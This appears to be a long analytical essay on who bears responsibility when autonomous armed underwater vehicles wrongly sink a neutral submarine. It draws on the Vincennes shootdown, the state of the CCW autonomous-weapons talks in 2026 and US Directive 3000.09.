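Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. They hold that Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, is clearly responsible for the killings by its child soldiers, along with the adults who helped him arm them. It is negligent to hand a dangerous task to someone who is only nearly competent to do it, as when someone gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home. On this view, a commander who launches a weapon without good reason to trust it is at fault for the launch, whatever the weapon does later.

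This is convincing when the commander had reason for doubt. It is less helpful when everyone took reasonable care, and Simpson and Müller concede that a gap remains there. They explain the gap with the example of a bridge, which engineers build to withstand specified loads and weather. They call this required reliability the bridge's tolerance level. If the bridge falls under conditions it should have withstood, the engineer, the inspector or the driver of an overloaded truck is responsible. If it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, nobody may be to blame, because making it stronger would have wasted resources.

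Navies regularly commission new classes of submarine and usually announce them, so meeting a neutral submarine of a new class is far more foreseeable than a 300-year flood. A classifier that fails whenever a new class appears was never fit for a long patrol. If the vehicle sank such a submarine, someone would probably be to blame by Simpson and Müller's standard, whether the engineers who left unfamiliar submarines out of the tests or the officials who accepted the results.

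Their other example, a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate, applies less well to vehicles that share a network. One bad reaction doesn't show that the drug is unsafe, so a regulator has to look at the rate across many patients. Patients mostly react independently, but vehicles with the same network can all go wrong at once, so a good overall record would reassure a regulator more than it should.

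Simpson and Müller think the decisive question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. That test is hard to meet here because the neutral crew bore part of the risk without agreeing to it or gaining anything from the patrol.

Another reply treats the weapon as a sophisticated tool and divides responsibility among the people who built, tested, approved and launched it. This describes such projects accurately, but it can leave no one accountable, because the person who labelled the recordings, the engineer who set the alarm threshold and the officer who drew the patrol area may each have done an acceptable job. Since 1988, American courts have also shielded military contractors from many lawsuits over faulty designs if the government approved the specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. This is similar to Sparrow's point about programmers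 who warn the buyer.

An officer could instead accept responsibility in advance. Navies already often remove a captain whose ship runs aground, even if the captain was asleep at the time. But losing a command is a much lighter penalty than prison, and a captain has influence over what happens through training the crew and setting the standing orders. Sparrow's charge of unfairness is justified unless an officer who agrees to answer for a vehicle has similar influence, including the right to refuse to launch it.

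### The state, the officer and the superior

The law asks different questions about the state that owns the vehicles, the individuals involved, and the commanders above them.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and nobody has to prove that a particular sailor was guilty. The neutral government needs to show that the vehicles belonged to that state and that the attack breached an obligation the state owed it. The state could not escape responsibility by arguing that software made the decision, because its navy deployed the software. It might plead an honest mistake, but lawyers disagree about how far that excuses a state that has used force against another's ship. If the plea fails, the state owes reparation, usually compensation and an apology.

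Criminal liability depends on the accused's state of mind. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, war crimes generally require intent and knowledge. An officer who believed that the vehicles would attack only enemy submarines had neither. In its 2003 Galić judgment, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. National military law can punish even a negligent failure of duty.

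The officer's liability therefore depends heavily on what they had been told. If they had seen figures like those in the earlier example, where 91% of alarms were false, and still let the vehicles fire without approval, they could hardly claim to be surprised by a wrongful attack. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the officer had read and understood the figures.

Command responsibility makes military commanders criminally liable for failing to control subordinates who commit crimes, if the commanders knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them punished. The "should have known" standard looks promising for autonomous weapons because it covers careless commanders as well as malicious ones.

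Under present law, command responsibility applies only if a human subordinate has committed a crime. Software has no intent, so it cannot commit one, and a commander cannot discipline it or send it for trial. Appointing an officer to command an uncrewed vehicle may help the vehicle qualify as a warship, but it does not make the vehicle that officer's subordinate. States could create an offence of failing to supervise an autonomous weapon, with the same "should have known" standard as command responsibility.

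The outcome for the neutral submarine depends on what investigators find.

| Finding | The state | The officer who launched the vehicles | The officer's superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests were thorough and gave no warning | May owe reparation, but can plead honest mistake | No crime | No crime |
| The officer knew that the classifier mislabelled unfamiliar submarines | Owes reparation, with a much weaker plea | Possibly reckless or negligent, depending on the court | Liable only if the officer's conduct was a crime that the superior should have prevented |
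| The officer set the vehicles to attack every submarine, knowing that neutral ones used the area | Owes reparation | Possibly guilty of a war crime | Liable after ignoring what the officer was doing |

For this attack, the most likely finding falls between the first two rows. The navy's tests were probably adequate for the submarines it had recorded but provided little evidence about others, and the officer probably received a summary. In that case, the state is much more likely to make a payment than a court is to convict anyone.

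### What accountability achieved after the Vincennes

Courts do not always punish human errors, so it would be unfair to judge this outcome as if they did. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the climbing Airbus for an attacking F-14 fighter.

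Investigators had excellent evidence. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that the ship's computers had stored the radar data and the operators' actions, and that couriers took the tapes to a navy laboratory under custody rules. Several operators remembered the aircraft descending through about 7,800 feet, but the tapes show that it never descended and was at nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired its first missile. The aircraft had sent only the type of identification signal that civilian aircraft use. The crew also linked a military signal to it, but that signal may have come from a plane on the ground, because an operator had left his equipment set to the airfield's range for almost 90 seconds.

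The inquiry could also trace how the mistake spread. One operator became convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 and kept announcing that it was losing height. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously fits the data to an expected story. The air-defence officer passed the reports to the captain without looking at the screen in front of him. Another officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. A sailor had checked the airline timetable but found no such flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, the flight's delay and a timetable that involved two time zones.

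Nobody was punished. The investigating admiral, William Fogarty, found no negligent or culpable conduct and recommended that the navy discipline no one. His superior, General George Crist, wanted to give the air-defence officer a non-punitive letter of censure. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, advised against it, and the defence secretary had it withdrawn. Crowe argued that Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide, had to rely on his team, and could reasonably believe what it told him. He assigned the principal responsibility to Iran because it had let an airliner fly into a battle.

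Accountability worked better in establishing the facts. Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and was outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted both. The navy also agreed to change the ship's displays and study the effects of stress. But the investigation had limits. Fogarty served on the staff of the command that ran the operation, and Crowe did not acknowledge until 1992, on television, that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters.

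The state eventually paid. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016) recounts that Iran complained to the International Civil Aviation Organization and, dissatisfied with its response, took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The United States had offered the families *ex gratia* payments, which a government makes without accepting a legal duty to pay. In February 1996 the two countries settled this and other disputes for $131.8 million, of which $61.8 million was for the airliner case, according to an award of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996). Because of the settlement, the International Court of Justice never ruled on whether the attack was unlawful.

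Defenders of autonomous weapons can find some support here. People were in control throughout, 290 people died, and no individual was held to account in any way that the victims' families would recognise. The radar data also showed the aircraft's height correctly while the crew got it wrong, and Fogarty thought that the captain might not have fired had he relied on the computer alone. That is evidence for better instruments, but not for letting the computer decide, because the system could not identify types of aircraft, which Crowe stressed remained a matter for human judgement.

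Sparrow could answer that responsibility was at least possible. A court martial could have tried Rogers or the air-defence officer, and the public could criticise the government's decision not to hold one. This is a fair distinction, but the inquiry's reasoning would easily carry over to machines. If a captain is blameless for trusting experienced colleagues who gave him false reports, an officer will probably be blameless for trusting an approved classifier. Sparrow had already asked in 2007 whether a pilot who relies on a computer's identification of a target is responsible if it is wrong. Requiring an officer to approve each attack would identify who made the decision, but that officer might have a good excuse if the attack was wrong.

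### When nobody sees the attack

The Vincennes investigators knew from the start which ship and aircraft were involved, and they had surviving witnesses and intact tapes. The government that lost the submarine might have none of this, and at first would know only that the boat had stopped reporting. When the Argentine submarine San Juan sank in November 2017 with 44 people on board, searchers took a year to find it, even though listening stations built to detect nuclear tests had recorded a sound near the site. In wartime, the neutral government would also have to decide whether to reveal where its submarine had been.

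Finding the wreck does not identify the attacker. After the South Korean corvette Cheonan sank in 2010, investigators blamed North Korea largely because a trawler had recovered torpedo parts from the seabed nearby. North Korea still denies responsibility. The water there was shallow, and in deep ocean searchers might never find such parts. Even a recovered fragment of a Mk 48 torpedo, for example, might not show whose vehicle fired it, because several navies use that model.

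*Caught in the Undertow* (Baker, 2025) examines attribution in peacetime confrontations. Ships are easiest to track when they broadcast their identity, which a covert vehicle will not do, and a state can act through a proxy and deny any link. Baker also expects manufacturers to simplify uncrewed craft, partly so that captors learn less from them. This would also leave investigators with less evidence to trace. These obstacles affect state responsibility most. It is the only kind of accountability that does not require a guilty individual, but it cannot be applied unless the state is identified.

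The navy that owns the vehicle may not know what happened either. If the vehicle is lost on the way home, its records are lost with it. If it returns, the navy would hold the only copy of the evidence against itself, and might be the only party that knows there was an attack. There is also no crew whose members might talk about a terrible mistake years later.

### Blame within a team

Investigators normally ask whether the harm would have happened without a particular person's act. Suppose the team's rule was to fire when at least two of its three vehicles labelled a contact hostile, and all three did. If investigators replay the attack with any one vehicle's label corrected, two hostile votes remain and the team still fires. By this test, no single vehicle's label caused the sinking.

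If they correct the shared network instead, all three votes change and the attack does not happen. It is therefore useful to ask who trained that network, on which recordings, and who approved it. A shared classifier makes the inquiry easier in this respect, because there is one cause to look for and an identical copy of the network should exist on shore.

A jointly trained pursuit policy is harder to examine. One vehicle may have driven the submarine towards a second, which blocked its escape while a third fired. Each move made sense only because of what the other vehicles were likely to do, and their shared reward in training does not show what each vehicle contributed. Investigators could replay the chase with one vehicle's actions changed, but its partners would respond differently, and the new chase might resemble nothing in their training. Vehicles that kept learning at sea are also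 harder to investigate, because the version of the policy that attacked may have existed only on board.

Despite these difficulties, the focus should stay on the people involved, because machines cannot bear blame. Investigators need to know how the three vehicles interacted so that they can tell whether the engineers could have foreseen the result and whether the officer received fair warning.

### Records, names and marks

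Tärnholm and Liwång want every decision to be traceable to both a moral consideration and a technical understanding of the system, partly to prevent accidents. They also cite the view that something non-human can be accountable without being responsible. For a vehicle, this is best read as meaning that it can supply a record of what happened even though it cannot deserve blame.

That record would be easy to store but difficult to get home. If a vehicle saved 1,000 bytes a minute on its position, contacts, labels and votes, a three-week patrol would produce about 30 megabytes. An hour of raw sound from one microphone would add about 72 megabytes. Sending 100 megabytes at 1 kilobit a second would take more than nine days. A buoy that the vehicle releases to guide rescuers could also carry a copy. Each vehicle in a team should keep its own record, so that losing one vehicle would not destroy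 all the evidence.

An enemy might recover the buoy, so the navy would encrypt its contents, and the neutral government could not read them without the navy's help. The navy could partly remedy this by depositing a digital fingerprint of the software with a trusted third party before launch. The fingerprint is a short code, computed from the files, that changes if anyone alters them. It would reveal nothing about how the classifier works, but investigators could use it to check that the software the navy later handed over was the same software the vehicles had carried.

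The records from before the patrol may matter more. They should show which recordings were used in training, who labelled them, which submarine classes were missing from the tests, and what was updated later. A program that crews can retrain in five minutes, like SensorMAX, could go through dozens of versions in a month, and an inquiry would need to know which one was running.

These records establish accountability when they name the people responsible for each decision. In *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini describe one function of human control as an "accountability attractor", which secures the legal conditions for holding someone responsible. A signature on a launch order does this only if the signer had the relevant facts and could refuse. If one person at the bottom of the chain signed for everything, that person would mostly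 be a scapegoat. It would be fairer for different officers to sign for the classifier, the patrol area and the launch, each with a statement of the known weaknesses.

Permanent marks on a vehicle's hull, and on torpedo parts likely to survive an explosion, would help a neutral state identify the owner. The marks need not be visible from a distance, so they would do little to reveal the vehicle on patrol. However, an enemy could forge them, and a government that wanted to deny its attacks would leave them off. Marks are therefore most useful for identifying states that intend to behave responsibly and have made a mistake.

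States could also agree to pay for such mistakes without proof of fault. They already accept this for objects that fall from space. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars under a 1972 convention, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. Under a similar rule for armed underwater vehicles, the neutral government would not have to prove what the engineers should have known, but it would still have to show whose vehicle had fired.

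## What have the international talks on autonomous weapons settled?

A duty to pay for such mistakes would need a treaty, and so would binding limits on the vehicles. Governments have discussed such limits mainly under the CCW, whose 128 member states include the leading naval powers. In September 2026, its group of governmental experts agreed on a non-binding text about autonomous weapons. The text lacks several rules from earlier drafts that would have mattered a great deal for learned underwater vehicles.

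### How the talks reached a two-year mandate

In 2013 the CCW's members called for an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. A formal expert group took over in 2017 and agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without first deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty.

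The group met for 30 days over the next three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals in the rolling text, and more and more states wanted to negotiate a treaty from it. In September 2025, 42 of them said so in a joint statement, which Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) called a highlight of the session. By August 2026, more than 70 had said they were ready to negotiate, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

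Support had been even wider in the UN General Assembly, whose disarmament committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, in November 2025 for a resolution urging the CCW's members to finish the elements with a view to negotiations. Russia and the United States voted against it, although the United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. Such resolutions are not binding, and the Assembly decides by majority, whereas a single member can block a decision in the CCW.

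The Seventh Review Conference in Geneva ended a day late, on 21 November 2026. It failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, the legal news service Jurist reported, and gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. The group will then recommend whether the draft should become a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In March, ThePrint reported that In den Bosch expected states to miss that deadline.

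Leaving the decision on the draft's legal status until last kept every government in the talks, but it may weaken the draft, because a government that fears a binding result has a reason to soften each sentence now in case it later becomes law.

### What the governments want

The United States called the September text a significant accomplishment at a preparatory meeting a week after it was agreed, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It asked for more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons, and for states to voluntarily exchange information on their own practice. In November it favoured voluntary norms over a treaty.

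Varella (2026) reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that the United States refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The United States has argued since at least 2018 that weapons should carry out their commander's intention, which may sometimes require less manual control. This makes sense for a homing torpedo but is less convincing for a team of underwater vehicles on patrol, which has to work out for itself which submarines are the enemy's.

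Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions. It considers existing humanitarian law sufficient, expects autonomous weapons to make compliance easier, and wants each state to choose its own form of human control. At the conference, according to Jurist, Russia raised procedural objections and cited its own earlier paper arguing for balancing humanitarian concerns against defence interests.

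China said only that it supports developing rules within the CCW and wants a mandate that everyone can accept. A 2022 Chinese working paper was more specific, proposing a ban on weapons with all five of these traits: they kill, they act without human involvement from start to finish, nobody can stop them, they attack regardless of the target, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A navy could keep almost any team of underwater vehicles out of that category by restricting its targets to submarines.

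Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that want a binding protocol. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment. According to *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), supporters mainly argue that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions date from a time when only people made those judgements. They add that a treaty would stop each country from developing its own interpretation.

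The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and any that target people directly. The treaty would limit the duration, area and scale of other autonomous weapons' use, and allow them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. During the conference, the ICRC called on states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Afterwards it said it regretted the outcome.

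The proposed ban on targeting people, which is also central to Stop Killer Robots' campaign, would barely affect a submarine hunt, because a torpedo's target is the boat, even though it may kill everyone on board. The ICRC's condition about civilians would matter more, because it would rule out a patrol at the mouth of a busy harbour, though it might permit one in an empty stretch of deep ocean.

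If the CCW talks fail over the next two years, the states that want a treaty could negotiate somewhere else. Governments did this in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel mines outside the CCW after its members had agreed only to restrict them. India, South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks between forums. The warning is serious for underwater vehicles because the United States, Russia and China, which have some of the largest programmes, would probably stay out. Britain, which owns Excalibur, asked for a new CCW mandate that builds on the agreed text but did not say whether the result should be binding.

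Existing law already forbids sinking a neutral submarine, as its defenders say, but it sets no figure for how long an armed vehicle may patrol out of contact or how much testing the vehicle needs first. A new instrument would be useful to the extent that it set such requirements.

### Could a team out of contact comply?

The December 2025 version of the text by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (CCW GGE on LAWS) contains prohibitions, measures to secure human control, and provisions on testing and accountability. The table applies these to three armed vehicles that use a learned policy to hunt submarines and that their operators cannot contact.

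| Provision, December 2025 | Could the team comply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or can never be used lawfully | Yes | Lawful use is possible in at least some waters |
| No use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" | Too vague to say | A boundary limits the effects, but how precisely must the commander anticipate them? |
| A human assesses the legal obligations | Too vague to say | Possible before launch, impossible at the moment of attack |
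| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Yes | Separate software can enforce them, and the text sets no maximum |
| No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Yes, if the policy is frozen | A team that keeps learning at sea might break the rule |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism for self-destruction or self-deactivation | Yes | A timer is enough |
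| Testing, including realistic simulations | Too vague to say | The text sets no pass mark |
| Individual accountability and internal investigations | Doubtful | The navy might never learn of a wrongful attack |

A navy could therefore send the team on a three-week silent patrol and plausibly argue that it had followed the text. Under the provision on deactivation, people should be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" the weapon should be able to disarm or destroy itself. On land or in the air, a state might provide both. Under water, the navy could rely on the "or" and have no means of recalling its vehicles, and a timer that disarmed them at the end of the third week would not protect a neutral submarine that met them in the first.

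In their amended mines protocol of 1996, the CCW's members set numerical limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90% of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If armed underwater vehicles had similar limits, engineers could test whether a vehicle met them and other governments could check. The rolling text has no such figures, presumably because the members would have to agree on them.

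Another measure would restrict autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects" to protect civilians. This would not protect the neutral crew in the earlier example, because a neutral navy's submarine is also a military object. That crew's protection comes from the rolling text's more general requirement to comply with international law, which includes the law of neutrality. A state could satisfy the restriction to military objects and still build a weapon that attacks every submarine it detects.

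The December text also let states keep prohibited weapons, in the smallest number necessary, for training and developing countermeasures. In den Bosch traced the idea to the treaty that bans cluster munitions. Critics replied that the treaty also requires states to report what they retain, and that the rolling text had left this out (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). A navy could easily invoke the exception because its submarine crews need to practise escaping from such weapons. Without reports, other states couldn't tell a team of vehicles kept for practice from an operational one.

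### "Control and human judgement"

The December text required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September the phrase had become "control and human judgement", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Human Rights Watch urged states to apply "human" to both words. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because other parts of the text make clear that people exercise the control.

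It is much less clear what counts as exercising judgement and control. Italy told the preparatory meeting that, under the agreed text, people may do so "directly or indirectly". A few hours before the text was adopted, Türkiye denied that the phrase sets any new legal standard or requires constant direct control throughout a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript of the session.

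Türkiye's second point is partly reasonable, because it would not be sensible to require constant direct control of a submerged vehicle. But if indirect control is enough and the text doesn't define it, an officer who loads a boundary, a target profile and a timer before launch can claim to have exercised indirect control for the whole patrol. This is close to the loose notion of control that Article 36 objected to in 2013.

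The November 2024 draft was stricter. According to Digital Watch, it prohibited systems that lacked context-appropriate human control. By December 2025, the text instead required states to ensure such control. Human Rights Watch wanted the prohibition stated explicitly, because the newer version did not make clear that a weapon without such control was banned. The difference is considerable for underwater teams, because a navy that must "ensure" control through a list of measures can argue that it did what was feasible at that depth, while a ban would oblige it to bring the vehicles within reach or keep them in port.

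### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

The rolling text had also called on states to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them, but the chair dropped the passage in his December 2025 revision. Human Rights Watch asked him to restore it, arguing that human control is not meaningful without these four qualities. Acheson reports that several other participants in a January consultation also regretted its removal.

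Some version of the passage seems to have returned. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, lists provisions on all four qualities among those states should preserve. But In den Bosch's summary of the adopted report a week later mentioned only a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and expected effects in different circumstances.

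If the four words were removed, losing "predictable" would matter least, since the December text already forbids using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate. "Reliable" adds a separate requirement. An officer who knows that 91% of a classifier's alarms are false can anticipate its effects quite well, but would expect a series of mistakes. Although the duty of distinction should prevent an attack based on those alarms anyway, a reliability requirement would apply earlier, when the navy decides whether to buy the system.

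"Explainable" is the hardest of the four to satisfy, because engineers can seldom fully explain why a neural network chose a particular label. A strict reading would bar such networks from autonomous weapons altogether, but the qualifier "adequately" makes that reading unlikely, and governments with large AI programmes would never have accepted it. In practice, legal reviewers would mostly have used the word as a reason to ask harder questions.

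"Traceable" is the most important word for underwater vehicles, because their own records may be the only evidence of an attack. The December text contains no express duty to keep such records. The general duty to investigate incidents may imply some record-keeping, but a navy that preferred not to know what happened could do very little and still comply.

### Rules on learning and retraining

The September text is weakest on software that changes. The December version required that a system be unable to "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Some observers thought "significantly" left too much room. By 1 September the draft was stricter, and Human Rights Watch described it as ensuring that only a human can change the target and mission parameters.

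That limit was dropped before the end of the week. France told the preparatory meeting that it was missing from the final report, along with legal reviews of modified systems, the technical details of testing, and the practical implementation of accountability. It seems to have been removed in the last hours, since Türkiye was still giving its interpretation of what looks like the same paragraph on the day of adoption. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of guidance on applying human judgement in practice. Its complaint may also cover the limits on area, duration and targets, which France did not list.

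The first omission would not affect a pursuit team with a frozen policy. Its vehicles constantly change course and swap roles, but these are choices within the mission. Only a policy that kept learning at sea, as Ma and colleagues propose, would have raised the question.

The missing reviews matter more, because nearly every navy will retrain its classifiers. The December text called for states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Without that sentence, a navy could put a vehicle through one legal review and then replace its sound classifier every week. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires states to review new weapons, and many lawyers would argue that this covers important modifications, but Türkiye and the United States, among others, have not joined the protocol. The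 United States told the meeting that the group had run out of time to agree on when and how to review modifications, and it named the subject as one for the next mandate. That is encouraging, because the subject is technical and does not depend on whether the instrument is binding.

The wording on reviews of new weapons may have become firmer. In December it was a recommendation that used "should", but the draft that Türkiye commented on used "must". Türkiye insisted that this only restated any obligations each state already had.

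### Accountability after an unseen attack

The December text places responsibility on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and rules out transferring it to machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomes this, and no government in the talks is known to have argued that a machine could bear the blame. But the principle doesn't help a court decide which person to blame.

States must also have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents. But if a vehicle was out of contact during its patrol, its navy may not know there is anything to investigate. The text does not require the navy to tell the government that lost the submarine, or to share its findings. France has said that practical accountability still needs work, which if anything understates the problem for these vehicles.

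### Do the talks cover the sea?

The December version of the rolling text does not mention ships, submarines, torpedoes or naval mines, but its definition of an autonomous weapon covers an armed underwater vehicle that selects its own targets. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia, Britain, China, the United States and nine other states discussed the agreed text and the next mandate, but none of them raised maritime systems.

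Autonomous weapons at sea have come up mainly in work alongside the negotiations. The UNIDIR compendium by Persi Paoli and colleagues includes naval scenarios, and UNODA lists four workshops based on it during the group's final session. The scenarios are exercises for lawyers and officers, and the compendium expressly offers no legal conclusions, so participating governments did not have to say what they thought about a torpedo-carrying vehicle.

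Diplomats may have overlooked the sea partly because the CCW's earlier protocol on mines left it out. That protocol, adopted in 1980 and amended in 1996, covers mines used on land, including those laid to block beaches and river crossings, but expressly excludes anti-ship mines at sea or in inland waterways. The self-destruction figures for scattered mines therefore never applied to naval mines. The main treaty on naval mines is still Hague Convention VIII of 1907.

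Only the mines protocol contains this exclusion. Each CCW protocol has its own scope, and a new one on autonomous weapons would apply under water unless its drafters decided otherwise. The December text expressly leaves room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and a navy that wanted to protect its torpedo-launching mines, or the vehicles that may succeed them, could cite the 1980 protocol as a precedent. The case for such an exemption would be weak, since the mines protocol was written for weapons that stay where someone puts them. But the delegates who meet in 2027 will include few naval specialists unless governments choose to send them, and an exemption for the sea might look like an easy concession.

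## What do military directives allow?

Without a treaty, a navy that wants to arm an underwater vehicle has to satisfy existing law and its own government's policy. The most detailed public policy is the US Directive 3000.09, which governs how the Pentagon develops, tests, approves and uses weapons with autonomous functions. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but most of them need approval from senior officials, who have a good deal of discretion under the directive.

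Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the original directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders still have to rely on the 2023 text.

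### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it doesn't define. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level varies with the weapon and the setting. On that reading, an officer can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to launch a weapon, without approving each attack.

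The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, and it sets out how to get approval for weapons that attack without further human input. Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

Congress may put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS notes that the bill does not explain what that judgment would look like. A statute would stop a later administration from quietly dropping the requirement, but designers of a submarine-hunting vehicle still would not know from it how much contact operators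 must keep with the vehicle. The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That could cover software that draws up target lists or chooses a patrol area before a vehicle leaves port.

### Who has to approve the weapon

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this senior review.

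| Exempt weapon | Could an armed underwater vehicle qualify? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Yes, if an operator selects every target and the vehicle has no mode intended for autonomous attack |
| Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks | Only as a guard, and only if a supervisor can stop it |
| Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels | Only as a guard, and only if a supervisor can stop it |
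| Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | With a jammer perhaps, but not with a torpedo |

The directive defines a supervised weapon as one that lets an operator step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. An operator cannot do this while a vehicle is on a silent patrol. An armed vehicle built to protect a navy's other underwater vehicles would therefore qualify for the exemption only if it had a communication link. Without one, the design would have to go to the senior officials.

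Before development, those officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon can keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, that its targeting accounts for "risks to non-targets", and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Those risks should include the risk of attacking a neutral submarine. An official who learned that 91% of a classifier's alarms were false, as in the earlier invented example, would have good grounds to refuse approval, but the directive sets no maximum error rate above which officials must refuse.

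The wording also leaves some uncertainty about vehicles that can operate either autonomously or semi-autonomously. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do, but exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review if it has no mode in which its owners *intend* it to act autonomously. A navy might install target-selection software, declare that it will always require an order to fire, and argue that no senior review is necessary. Commanders may not later use the vehicle outside the exemption without specific approval, however. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tighter definitions because people routinely conflate the categories, and these would help with dual-mode underwater vehicles.

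The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of these waivers, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or those that did had received waivers. DefenseScoop says the department has disclosed little about which weapons have been reviewed, so the public cannot know whether they include an underwater vehicle.

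The directive also restricts experiments less than weapons meant for operational use. Its definition of "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments, and formal development begins only after a project has passed an early design stage. An American team could probably fire a practice torpedo from a prototype, much as the British team did with Excalibur, before the senior officials had to make any decision.

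### Testing and retraining

The testing rules fit learned vehicles surprisingly well. Weapons must undergo realistic trials against "adaptive adversaries", including an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. For a team of vehicles that learned to pursue together, this would mean testing the whole team against a submarine crew that tries to escape and uses decoys, as well as testing each vehicle alone.

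The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to develop minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Its glossary says that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never attacking. That is a reasonable principle for any weapon a military intends to use. But it also gives a navy room to accept more mistaken attacks when the mission is important enough, without any say for those at risk, such as the crew of a neutral submarine.

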